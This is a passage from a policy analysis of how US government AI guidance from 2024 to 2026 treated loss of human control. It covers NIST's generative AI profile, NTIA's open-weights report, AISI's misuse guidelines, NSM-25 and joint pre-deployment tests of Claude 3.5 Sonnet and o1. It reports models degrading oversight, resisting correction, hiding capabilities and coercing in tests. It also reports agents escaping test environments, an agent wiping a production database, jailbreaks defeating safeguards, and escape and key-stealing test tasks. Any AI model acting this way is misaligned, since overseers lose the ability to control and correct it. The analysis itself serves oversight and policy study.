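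Some of the deleted material reappeared elsewhere. The final definition of confabulation has a new clause about false content by which users "may be misled or deceived", and the text below it calls the extent to which language models can deceive people an emerging area of study. The entry treats deception as a result of error. It would cover a model that confidently gives a doctor a wrong diagnosis, but it is a poor match for a model that conceals its actions from the people supervising it. An appendix also still mentions misalignment between "systems and users", as one of several problems that acceptable-use policies might reduce.

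The evidence rule is the obvious explanation for the deletions, but NIST may also have wanted to make the entry more coherent. It removed misuse by people from the same definition, even though misuse was not considered speculative. Murray and colleagues had complained that the entry mixed very different problems, citing people's aversion to automation and "deceptive model capabilities". MIRI made a similar point, arguing that misaligned goals can cause problems without any human interaction. Both wanted NIST to give these dangers separate entries. NIST removed them from the old entry without creating new ones, so the final Profile contained less than the draft about AI systems that work against their overseers.

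The result shows some sign of haste. In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping the twelve risks into malfunction, misuse and wider social harms, a scheme based partly on an interim international report on AI safety. NIST places human-AI configuration under misuse, although it had just removed misuse from that risk's definition. Murray and colleagues had cited the same report to support their proposed entry on loss of control.

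The profile kept over-reliance, which bears on the gradual, "passive" kind of loss of control. NIST treats it as a problem of people trusting AI output too much, and does not consider the case where an organisation has depended on a system for so long that nobody there could take over its work.

### Actions that bear on control

The Profile's list of twelve risks does not include loss of control, but several of its 212 actions would help an organisation stay in control of an AI system.

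| Code | Suggested action | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-007 | Plan how to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk | The organisation decides what is unacceptable |
| GV-1.7-001 | Have protocols to ensure that systems can be deactivated when necessary | No mention of a system that resists |
| MG-2.4-002, MG-2.4-004 | Set criteria for deactivating a system, and escalate incidents that meet them | Mainly about who decides, and when |
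| MS-4.2-004 | Record when people or other systems override the AI's decisions | Looks only for links to content provenance |
| MG-3.2-006 | Monitor output in real time and alert a human to deviations | Covers only content provenance |
| MS-2.7-001 | Assess security threats, including "autonomous agents" | One item in a long list, with no explanation |

The working group's remit affected the actions on overrides and real-time alerts. Staff who follow the override action would record every time they had to overrule the system, which is useful information about control, but would then ask only whether the problem involved the origin of some content.

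The material on deactivation is more substantial. Even before the order, NIST's January 2023 framework recommended mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. The Profile repeats that recommendation and adds actions on criteria, escalation, repairs and communication. In these actions, the Profile assumes that a system will stop once the right person decides to stop it, which was reasonable for the chatbots of 2024.

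None of the actions involves monitoring what an autonomous system does. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had suggested that NIST include such monitoring under Govern 3.2, the heading on human oversight, along with built-in mechanisms for human operators to intervene and take control. The final version of Govern 3.2 has neither.

NIST was more receptive to MIRI, up to a point. Five of the final actions match MIRI's proposals so closely that NIST almost certainly took them from its letter:

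| MIRI's proposal | Final Profile |
|---|---|
| Protocols to ensure that systems can be deactivated, "even in the face of strong incentives to the contrary" | The same protocols, without the words about incentives (GV-1.7-001) |
| Evaluate a system for "its ability to circumvent security and safety measures" | Evaluate a system's "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures" (MS-2.6-007) |
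| Verify that security and safety measures still work | Verify that security measures still work (MS-2.7-009) |
| Detect use in a new domain, for example after a system gains new information or capabilities | The same, without the example (MP-4.1-008) |
| Review guardrails in novel circumstances, and the reasons for judging the system safe | Almost unchanged (MS-2.5-006) |

The change to the second proposal matters most. MIRI wanted organisations to find out whether an AI system could get around the measures meant to contain it. NIST's version is about weaknesses in the system that someone, presumably a person, might exploit. A team following MIRI's wording might test whether a model disables its own monitoring, while a team following NIST's would probably look for prompts that trick the model into answering forbidden questions.

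NIST did not adopt MIRI's more demanding ideas. MIRI wanted developers to evaluate whether a system could evade or manipulate evaluations, and to make an affirmative case for safety before continuing work on a system capable of large-scale harm.

### The argument over the rule

The main argument for the evidence rule is that people have to be able to use the guidance. NIST's list of commenters on the draft includes the American Bankers Association, a group of music-industry associations and the imaging division of a medical technology association. A bank that buys a chatbot can check whether it leaks customer data, but in 2024 it had no accepted way to check whether the underlying model would deceive its overseers, and it could not have retrained a model that would. The draft was already unwieldy. Murray and colleagues, who wanted more risks on the list, also complained that the draft had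 hundreds of "foundational" actions and asked NIST to mark a smaller core.

Some reviewers wanted NIST to stay closer to familiar harms. EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation, recommended treating generative AI risks as extensions of the general AI risks in the 2023 framework. Lawyers who advise companies seem to have found the final version practical: Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) credits it with "clear guidance" on matters such as human review, documentation and management oversight. Even MIRI conceded that AI systems at the time lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment seriously dangerous.

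Keeping the profile usable is a better reason for not asking banks to address loss of control than for omitting the risk entirely. NIST stated that not every action applies to every organisation, and it wrote some only for developers. One of these, GV-1.3-003, recommends a plan for testing dangerous CBRN and cyber capabilities "before developing highly capable models". NIST could have added deception or resistance to shutdown to that plan without creating work for those who only use a chatbot.

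Contrary to the usual objection to such a rule, a risk can make the list before it has caused harm. CBRN was included without any evidence that AI had contributed to an attack. But the rule does make the list depend on research that somebody has already chosen to do, and the list influences what companies test. A company that tests only for listed risks will not produce the evidence needed to add a new one. Academics and government testers can produce it, though they often have less access to unreleased models than the developers do.

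MIRI wanted developers to forecast the risks of future systems and address them before building those systems. It also warned that if a risk is hard to measure, "it should not be implicitly assumed that the risk is small". NIST gave other organisations similar advice. Action MS-1.1-009 recommends that they document the risks they cannot measure and explain why, but NIST did not do the same for the risks it left out of its own list.

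The demand for evidence also affects the Profile's advice on whistleblowers. NIST suggests protecting people who report that their organisation has broken the law, has already caused harm, or poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. An engineer who suspected that a model was hiding its abilities, but could not yet prove it, might not qualify for protection.

On balance, the rule was sensible for guidance aimed at thousands of ordinary organisations but poorly suited to the few companies building the most capable models. NIST also applied it unevenly. It accepted reassuring studies as sufficient evidence for listing biological weapons as a risk, but removed deception even though experiments on it already existed.

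The evidence on control has grown since then. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Musheno writes that models in staged tests have degraded oversight, resisted correction, hidden their capabilities and used coercion to reach their goals. Musheno adds that studies have not shown that deployed models have lasting objectives incompatible with human control. Even so, this is more evidence than NIST had on biological weapons in July 2024, and NIST would find it hard to exclude loss of control today if it applied the same rule consistently.

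NIST promised to add risks in future revisions as evidence emerged. An unsigned reference page, *NIST AI 600-1*, reported in early 2026 that the Profile had not changed since July 2024 and that NIST had announced no extension to cover AI agents.

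## The open-weights report and the misuse guidelines

In July 2024, when NIST finished the Profile, the Commerce Department published two other documents that started from Executive Order 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model. They were an NTIA report on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and a first draft of misuse guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a body within NIST. Both quote the order's three example dangers, including the evasion of human control, but deal mainly with weapons and cyberattacks. NTIA set evasion of human control aside because it considered the danger speculative, and AISI limited its guidelines to harm that people cause on purpose.

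### Footnote 7

The order's definition appears in the *Glossary* of NTIA's report. NTIA explains in footnote 7 why the report has so little about the third criterion.

NTIA took the criterion to mean "the as-yet speculative risk that AI systems will evade human control". This makes the AI system the one evading control, whereas the order didn't specify who or what would do so. NTIA also broadened the criterion. The order specified deception or obfuscation as the means of evasion, but NTIA treated these as examples and added self-replication.

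The argument for setting the risk aside has four steps:

1. To cause harm through loss of control, an AI system would probably need abilities beyond those of any known system. It would also need more permissions and resources than people were giving to AI at the time.
2. The agents of 2024 could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. NTIA quoted Hague, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who found that agents had succeeded in the video game Minecraft but were mostly too unreliable for real-life use.
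3. Open weights make the limits on permissions less reassuring. People who download a model can remove superficial safeguards, customise it, and run it with more permissions than its developer intended.
4. Work on capable agents was at such an early stage that the report could not yet "meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth".

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the claim about abilities. In 2024, someone could have downloaded a model and given it a bank account and full control of a server, but the model would probably have failed at any long task. If agents became competent, the point about open weights would be a reason for concern, because developers can't decide how much access a model has after they release its weights.

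NTIA was therefore making a claim about 2024, and it appears to have meant the word "yet." Its approach resembles the evidence rule in NIST's Profile, but NTIA named the risk it was leaving out and explained what would have to change before that risk became serious.

### What the report recommended

In the body of the report, NTIA considers "two discrete public safety risks" (CBRN weapons and offensive cyber operations), which match the order's first two examples. It does not give the evasion of human control an equivalent discussion, although it includes a broad category for uncertainty about future risks and benefits.

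Deception does appear in NTIA's *Recommendations*, in a list of subjects for government research: CBRN risks, especially biological ones, then cybersecurity, then "risks of human deception". The order suggests that NTIA was working from the definition. But "human deception" most naturally means deceiving people, as a faked video of a politician does, and the recommendation doesn't mention control or oversight. Researchers could follow it without testing whether a model misleads its operators.

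NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights but did not rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act when a risk crossed one. Officials would keep a list of possible risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would choose warning signs, a threshold for each sign, and possible responses.

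This system would suit loss of control quite well. One of NTIA's examples of a warning sign is the ability of AI agents "to manipulate the external environment". Officials might watch for closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that disable their own monitoring during tests, and decide beforehand how much of this behaviour would justify keeping similar models' weights private. NTIA's recommendations only mention agents' abilities as a possible indicator, without setting a threshold or a response.

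The timing of any response would matter because nobody can recall weights once they are public. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. A government that watches closed models can use that time to prepare. The runway is a reasonable answer to the worry that NTIA was waiting too long for evidence, but only if somebody tests closed models for the relevant behaviour. NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks of foundation models.

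NTIA also doubted that the size condition in the order's definition would remain useful. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, was too small to meet the definition but outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. NTIA listed ten factors that officials could use to decide which models to monitor, including training data, versatility and measured performance. The list omits the permissions people give a model, even though footnote 7 treats permissions as one of the two things a system would need to cause harm by escaping control. The list is not exhaustive, but the omission reflects the report's focus on models, since permissions depend on how someone uses a model.

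Evasion of control appears once more, in a footnote about the First Amendment. Restrictions on publishing model weights might violate the amendment's protection of free speech if courts decide that weights are a form of expression. NTIA suggested that a restriction would face fewer legal challenges if it were based on something non-expressive, such as "a model's demonstrated capability to evade human control". NTIA was therefore using a danger it thought too speculative to discuss in depth as its example of a legally safer reason to restrict a model. A court would want evidence that a model had demonstrated this capability, but the report did not specifically ask anyone to gather it.

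### The footnote's premises in late 2026

NTIA's premise about agents' abilities was fair in July 2024 but no longer holds, because agents now do complex work on their own. The ones that broke out of test environments in summer 2026 also got past limits their operators had set, which is close to what the third criterion describes.

The premise about permissions has failed too. Stix and colleagues discuss a coding system that wiped a company's production database using access its operators had granted for ordinary work. Nobody had to download a model and remove its safeguards first.

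It is harder to judge the claim that harm from loss of control would require abilities beyond those of known systems, because the answer depends on how much harm is meant. Wiping the database caused harm and took no extraordinary ability. An agent that people could never stop would be a different matter, and neither the database incident nor the summer's breakouts shows that such an agent exists. "Speculative" is still a fair description of permanent loss of control, but not of agents temporarily evading particular controls.

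NTIA's account of open weights is still true, and it matters more now that agents are competent. People can still remove a downloaded model's safeguards and give it whatever access they like, and the model is now much more likely to be able to use it. If NTIA applied the same reasoning today, it would have to discuss loss of control in the body of the report.

### Two drafts on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) is a set of voluntary guidelines, mainly for the companies that first develop these models. The institute published one draft in 2024 and another six months later, in 2025.

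| Feature | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Deliberate misuse | Deliberate misuse |
| Order's definition | Quoted with all three dangers | Quoted with all three dangers |
| Misuses named in the introduction | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; deception and obfuscation; sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images | The same, without deception and obfuscation |
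| Accidental harm to public safety | Excluded in an endnote | Excluded in a footnote |
| Limits on risk | The company sets a threshold for each threat | The company matches safeguards to the model's expected abilities |
| Appendices on particular risks | None | Chemical and biological misuse; cyber misuse |
| Approximate length before the notes | 20 pages | 60 pages |

The July introduction lists "aid deception and obfuscation" among the ways people can misuse a model. The words come from the order's third criterion, where deception was a means by which a model might permit the evasion of human control. AISI left out the reference to control, so the phrase now covers misuse that involves no loss of control, such as a fraudster having a chatbot write a convincing fake invoice.

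AISI removed even this phrase in January. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the announcement of the second draft, lists five main changes but not the deletion. AISI may simply have wanted a tidier list, since deception is usually a step towards some other harm, and the new cyber appendix covers phishing and other tricks. The phrase also had little practical effect in July, because the first draft already left deception out of its advice to companies on which known misuses to consider.

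Both drafts give developers seven objectives, in the same order: identify how people might misuse the model, plan for those risks, protect the model from theft, measure the risks, reduce them before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and publish what they have done. AISI reworded every objective, and some of its changes to the supporting advice made the guidelines less demanding. The first draft advised companies to decide what level of misuse risk they would not accept, and raised the possibility of not developing a model if safeguards were inadequate. The second dropped the separate step of setting an unacceptable level, and its table of safeguards mentions delaying development instead.

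The new appendices take up nearly half of the second draft, and NIST's announcement describes their subjects as "high-priority public safety and national security domains". The chemical and biological appendix helps a company to work out which attackers a model might assist and which obstacles it might remove, such as a lack of laboratory skill. The cyber appendix includes a simple calculation. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20 per cent of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80 per cent as long as before, so the attacker can attempt more of them:

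1 / (1 − 0.20) = 1.25

That is 25 per cent more attacks in the same time. If each attack does as much damage as before, the model adds risk equal to a quarter of the harm such attacks already cause. AISI warned that real effects are unlikely to be so linear, because the additional targets may be harder to break into, or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers.

This is an example of "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. NTIA used the same idea. It works well for misuse, because attackers already exist and there are figures on the damage they do. It is much harder to apply to an agent that acts without instructions, because there is no attacker for the model to help and very little past damage to use as a baseline.

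### What a limit to misuse leaves out

AISI defined misuse risk as the risk that somebody will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. The guidelines therefore exclude accidental harm. This exclusion covers a model that gives a hospital the wrong dose by mistake, and also the quite different case of a model that conceals its actions from the hospital's staff.

The exclusion affects every later stage of the process. Before training a model, a developer following the second draft writes "threat profiles", which each identify a malicious task, who might attempt it, how they could use the model, and how harm would result. The developer then designs tests, safeguards and monitoring around these profiles. If a company's agent might switch off a server's logging because the logs slow down its work, that risk does not fit a threat profile because no malicious person is involved. The developer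 would have no reason under these guidelines to test for that behaviour or watch for it after release.

The red-team exercises have the same limit. AISI's glossary defines red-teaming broadly enough to include a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but the recommended exercises test only whether threat actors could get past a model's safeguards. A model that sometimes misbehaves without an attacker's involvement might still pass.

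Neither draft makes recommendations about actions that a model takes uninstructed. The second draft does discuss autonomy, but in cases where a person intends harm and automation makes it easier to carry out. An appendix on measurement includes tests of "fully autonomous" systems and explains that some parts of a misuse scenario may be fully automated, even though a malicious person usually gives the instructions. The cyber appendix considers agents that could carry out an entire attack with little human oversight.

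The chemical and biological appendix comes closest to an exception. It suggests that organisations might also assess unintentional harm, but the harm it describes is still caused by people, specifically researchers who lack safety expertise.

Some of the advice would nonetheless help with loss of control. Restricting access to a model's weights, requiring two people to approve that access, and blocking large transfers of data would make it harder for a model to copy itself to an outside machine. Tests of hacking ability would show whether an agent could break through its operator's defences. But AISI advised testers to get the best performance they could out of a model, because a determined attacker would do the same, so such tests reveal much less about what a model does unprompted than about what it can do.

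### Whether the narrow scope was justified

The order told the Commerce Department to produce guidelines for managing the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of dual-use foundation models, and both drafts quote that instruction. The order did not require AISI to limit itself to misuse. The government chose the narrower scope, and neither draft explains why.

There was a good practical case for focusing on misuse. Security experts already knew how to study criminals and hostile states, and AISI could adapt their methods. No comparable methods existed for studying AI systems that evade their operators. The evidence on misuse was itself uncertain at the time of the first draft. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's comments on that draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues thought that few models, if any, then posed serious risks.

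Even organisations that worried about loss of control accepted the focus on misuse, expecting more guidance to follow. MIRI (2024) wrote that it looked forward to guidance on accidents and misalignment. It also pointed out that the categories of risk affect each other, because malicious people may run powerful models carelessly, making accidents more likely. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) agreed that the document "appropriately focuses on misuse risk" but asked NIST for a companion document on technical risks such as misalignment and loss of control.

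Others wanted changes to the guidelines themselves. Schuett and colleagues asked AISI to explain how companies should monitor AI agents after release. The second draft's section on monitoring still does not mention agents. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, proposed in its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) that companies treat an AI model as a possible insider threat. AISI had already advised companies to consider employees who might behave maliciously or help an outside attacker. The institute was concerned about agents that have legitimate access to a company's systems but drift from their intended task, perhaps colluding with other agents to bypass controls.

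The insider proposal is a good one because companies already limit what any one employee can do and record who did what. They could apply similar measures to an agent without first settling whether it has goals of its own. But the proposal doesn't fit AISI's definition of misuse, because an agent that drifts from its task is not a person deliberately misusing a model. AISI would have had to widen the guidelines' scope or put the advice elsewhere. The institute called the subject "as yet underdeveloped".

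Starting with misuse was reasonable, but without the companion document, a company could follow all of AISI's advice on dual-use foundation models and do nothing specifically about evasion of human control, the third danger in the definition of such a model.

### An unfinished document

AISI released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the order that the draft partly relied on. Under the new administration, NIST updated its announcement on 4 February and continued to invite comments on the draft until 15 March.

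No final version of the guidelines seems to have appeared. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a company blog post updated in March 2026, still calls them a draft and describes the project as active as of August 2025. The update is weak evidence because it also refers to the March 2025 comment deadline as if it had not yet passed.

The misuse guidelines would have been voluntary even in final form, so NIST did not change companies' legal duties by leaving them unfinished. But people who write contracts and statutes have little reason to require companies to follow a draft that NIST might still change.

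## The 2024 national security memorandum and the first model tests

On 24 October 2024, three months after NTIA had called the evasion of human control speculative, President Biden told AISI to test leading AI models for the ability to do harm on their own. The instruction appears in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, which Executive Order 14110 had required. The order had named the evasion of human control as a danger but hadn't required tests for it. The memorandum's testing instructions mention neither loss of control nor deception, but they cover two abilities that would make loss of control more likely. Official interest in loss of control therefore didn't simply decline after 2023.

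The memorandum also treated AI safety more broadly than AISI's misuse guidelines, defining it as reducing harm from "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior". It used the order's definitions, so "dual-use foundation model" still included the third criterion.

### What AISI had to test

AISI had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their public release, but companies could refuse to take part. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, the memorandum defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance on public benchmarks or similar assessments. AISI could therefore pursue tests of models below the order's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

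The tests had to assess whether a model could:

- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior";
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities.

AISI could add other risks that it identified.

The phrase about malicious behaviour could describe an agent that runs a fraud for a criminal from start to finish without supervision, or one that begins to do harm when nobody has told it to. The word "malicious" fits the first reading better, since malice normally belongs to a person. But cyber operations already had their own entry, and the White House listed "system autonomy" beside cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons in a separate instruction to build a permanent testing programme, without mentioning malice. The drafters probably wanted AISI to measure how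 well models act independently, whoever sets the goal.

Autonomy matters for loss of control because it leaves people fewer chances to intervene. In July, NTIA had set the danger aside partly because AI agents still had little autonomy. Regular tests of autonomy would show when that was no longer true.

The link between automated AI development and loss of control is less direct. If a model can build and deploy other models, people have fewer chances to inspect each step, and abilities may advance faster than anyone can test them. A model that can't evade its operators might also help build one that can. The White House didn't make this argument, and its wording covers only the development of models with the other abilities on the list.

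A highly autonomous agent can still stop when its operator tells it to, so a high score on either ability would not by itself show that people were losing control. The list did not include deception, the means of evasion that the order specified, though AISI could have added it as another risk.

### Which agency tested for what

The White House divided the work among several agencies, and gave autonomy much less support than the other subjects.

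| Danger | AISI's unclassified tests | Named in AISI's guidance for developers | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Yes | Yes | NSA |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI plan them together |
| Nuclear and radiological | No | No | Energy |
| Autonomous malicious behaviour | Yes | No | No agency named |
| Automated development of other models | Yes | No | No agency named |

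The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether AI systems, "if misused", could accelerate cyberattacks. The Department of Energy had the same deadline to work towards nuclear and radiological tests, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The department then had to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it.

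The White House spread work on chemical and biological threats across several agencies, although Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the Department of Homeland Security as responsible for it. Homeland Security, the Department of Energy and AISI had to write a joint plan for classified tests. Energy also had to set up pilot facilities, and Homeland Security had to supply information on threats. Every agency that tested AI systems had to share its results with AISI within 30 days.

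No other agency had a comparable assignment on autonomy. The White House also did not include autonomy in the topics it set for AISI's guidance to developers. Those topics were biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, social harms such as harassment, measures against malicious use, tests of those measures, and general risk management. A company could therefore learn from AISI that its model was unusually autonomous without having any federal advice on what to do about it.

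The memorandum directed eight agencies to prioritize AI safety research. It suggested interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, as one possible subject. Interpretability research might eventually help people detect a model that deceives them, but the White House did not give that as the reason.

### Human control of military decisions

The memorandum also discusses human control in a different sense, meaning who has authority to make military decisions. The White House wanted military uses of AI to stay within "a responsible human chain of command and control" and to respect the President's power to decide when to order operations.

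The detailed rules are in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* dates to the same day. The framework prohibited agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose of removing a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the President's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The ban covered actions that inform those decisions as well as actions that carry them out, so it could apply to assessing an incoming attack. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. The framework left autonomous weapons to an existing Defense Department policy, Directive 3000.09.

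A system can satisfy the military requirement and still be out of control in the sense that concerns AI safety researchers. For example, a human is in the loop if an officer approves every strike, but the AI system that prepares the options may be deceiving that officer by hiding information. Conversely, a missile defence system may fire without human approval because there is no time to get it, and still shut down reliably when a commander orders it to.

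The two senses are closest in the framework's list of "high-impact" uses, which needed extra safeguards. The list includes malicious software designed to let AI write or rewrite code without human oversight in ways that risk unintended operation, autonomous spread or physical damage to critical infrastructure. An American cyber weapon that spread beyond its target and could not be recalled would be a loss of control, even though the government had chosen to release it. The framework did not ban such software, but it required agencies to weigh the benefits against the risks, test the software in realistic conditions, train its operators, guard against over-reliance and monitor it in use. Agencies could also seek waivers.

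The nuclear prohibition is also limited, because it depends on intent. It bars an agency from deliberately replacing an officer with an AI system, but its wording does not clearly cover officers who gradually stop questioning the system's advice while formally remaining in the loop. The safeguard against over-reliance addressed this problem more directly.

In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from AI. A year later, *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found little clarity about how states defined "human control" or "human-in-the-loop". Statements like the presidents' show concern about delegating decisions to machines, but they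 are poor evidence that officials feared machines would resist people.

### AISI's agreements and task force

AISI had arranged access to unreleased models before the memorandum was issued. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024, the first of their kind between the US government and AI companies. Each company agreed to a framework for giving AISI access to its major new models before and after release. The parties also planned joint research on evaluating capabilities and reducing risks. AISI intended to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement doesn't mention any power to delay a release.

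On 20 November, AISI set up a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, which it presented as a way to carry out the memorandum. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists AISI as chair. It says the first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and included the NSA, CISA and ten national laboratories. Members would jointly develop tests and run red-teaming exercises.

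NIST listed the task force's subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". Autonomy may have come under "and more", but the memorandum had listed it separately four weeks earlier. The announcement also described the work as a way to stop adversaries from misusing American technology. This is unsurprising, since most of the members were agencies that deal with weapons, hackers or disease.

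### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The American and British institutes jointly tested two models in late 2024. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, two days before Biden issued the memorandum. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the results in November, covering four domains: biology, cyber operations, software and AI development, and safeguards against misuse. The second was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on the first three domains for o1 but not on safeguards.

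Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. The testers' software gave the model a description of the task and the tools it could use, and the model replied with a proposed action. The software ran that action in an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and prompted the model for its next step. This continued until the model finished the task or reached its step limit.

The cyber challenges were mostly "capture the flag" exercises, in which a competitor breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. In the AI development test, MLAgentBench, agents had to improve other machine learning models or make them run faster. A score of 0 per cent meant no improvement on the starting point, and 100 per cent meant matching the best human result.

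| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber tasks for technical non-experts | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber tasks for apprentices | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: MLAgentBench | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: machine learning tasks | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
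| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these gaps are small. There were 14 apprentice-level tasks in the British test of Sonnet, so the difference between 36 and 29 per cent is the difference between solving five and solving four. The institutes expressed uncertainty as a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For five successes in 14, that gives:

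√(5/14 × 9/14) / √14 ≈ 0.13

The uncertainty of 13 percentage points is nearly twice the gap between the models. In the American cyber test, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The gap was larger for o1, which solved 18 challenges to the comparison model's 14.

It makes little sense to compare Sonnet's 57 per cent on MLAgentBench with o1's 48 per cent, because AISI changed the test before using it on o1. AISI raised the number of attempts at each task from five to ten and the limit on messages from 60 to 100. The report on Sonnet also gives two scores for the best comparison model, 48 per cent in the text and 46 per cent in the table of results.

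AISI tested biology skills with 1,166 multiple-choice questions on practical research, such as interpreting DNA sequences and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The upgraded Sonnet, which had software tools for two of the five question sets, scored well below human experts on three sets, about level on one and slightly ahead on DNA and protein sequences. o1 scored below the experts on four sets and about level on the fifth. When AISI rewrote some of the sequence questions so that o1 had to produce its own answers, o1's scores generally fell, which suggests the multiple-choice format had made it look more capable than it was.

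The safeguards test was the least reassuring for Anthropic. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) defeated the safeguards in most cases. British testers found the same using both public and private methods. Earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

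The institutes had limited time with each model and warned that their results did not show whether either was safe to release. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user might have got better performance by spending more. The version of o1 they tested had trouble using tools, which may have lowered its scores further.

AISI took part in one other exercise that autumn, running three general benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with its British and Singaporean counterparts. NIST said the aim was to learn how to test jointly, and the exercise produced little new information about the model.

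### How far the tests covered control

No domain in either test measured whether a model would evade human oversight. The safeguards test had the closest name, but it examined whether people could get past the model's defences.

Both tests partly covered the memorandum's two control-related abilities. Agents had to plan and carry out cyber tasks without help, which is a form of autonomous malicious behaviour, and MLAgentBench measured part of the work of building other models. In the report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI gave two reasons for testing models' ability to develop AI. Automation might speed up progress and make safety harder to study, and a model that couldn't mount cyberattacks might help somebody build one that could. The first reason applies to loss of control among other risks, while the second concerns specialised harmful models, much like the memorandum's wording.

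Officials could also have learned something about a model's ability to escape from a few of the tasks. One British cyber task required the agent to break out of a "chroot jail", a restricted area meant to keep a program away from the rest of a computer. Another was to build a fake version of Anthropic's service that would trick users into handing over their access keys, which an agent could use to run a model at someone else's expense. The upgraded Sonnet succeeded at this second task in 20 per cent of attempts, compared with 50 per cent for the older version.

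In these tasks, however, the testers told the model to break out or steal. To learn whether it would do such things unasked, a tester might give an agent an ordinary job and a way to switch off its monitoring, then see what it does.

Existing records of the tests could have offered some clues, but the people who reviewed them were not assigned to look for deception. British staff read some of Sonnet's attempts and commented on its problem-solving, noting for example that it tried varied solutions without testing them first. American experts from AISI, CISA and the NSA reviewed o1's cyber transcripts and were asked about matters such as the realism of the tasks and the models' strengths and limitations.

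The Sonnet test did not cover evasion of oversight, which was understandable for a first attempt. AISI had public benchmarks for biology, hacking and machine learning, but none as well established for that. It also chose the test's domains before the memorandum came out, and the memorandum did not call for tests of deception.

### What remained in force

The memorandum, NSM-25, seems to have outlasted the order that called for it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced NSM-25, together with "associated guidance", only on 5 June 2026. The rescission would have been unnecessary if he had already withdrawn NSM-25. The instruction to test for autonomy, the division of work among agencies and the framework's nuclear prohibition therefore all probably remained formally in force throughout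 2025.

Most of the memorandum's deadlines fell after the change of administration, so its formal survival is weak evidence of how fully agencies carried it out. The task force continued after the Commerce Department renamed AISI in June 2025, and NIST reported in May 2026 that the task force had participants from more than ten agencies.

The public text of the 2026 memorandum contains neither the 2024 list of model tests nor the explicit rule about humans in nuclear decisions. It orders an update to Directive 3000.09 and provides for a classified annex, so a similar nuclear rule may exist in a document the public cannot read.

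## The 2025 repeal and the AI Safety Institute's new mandate

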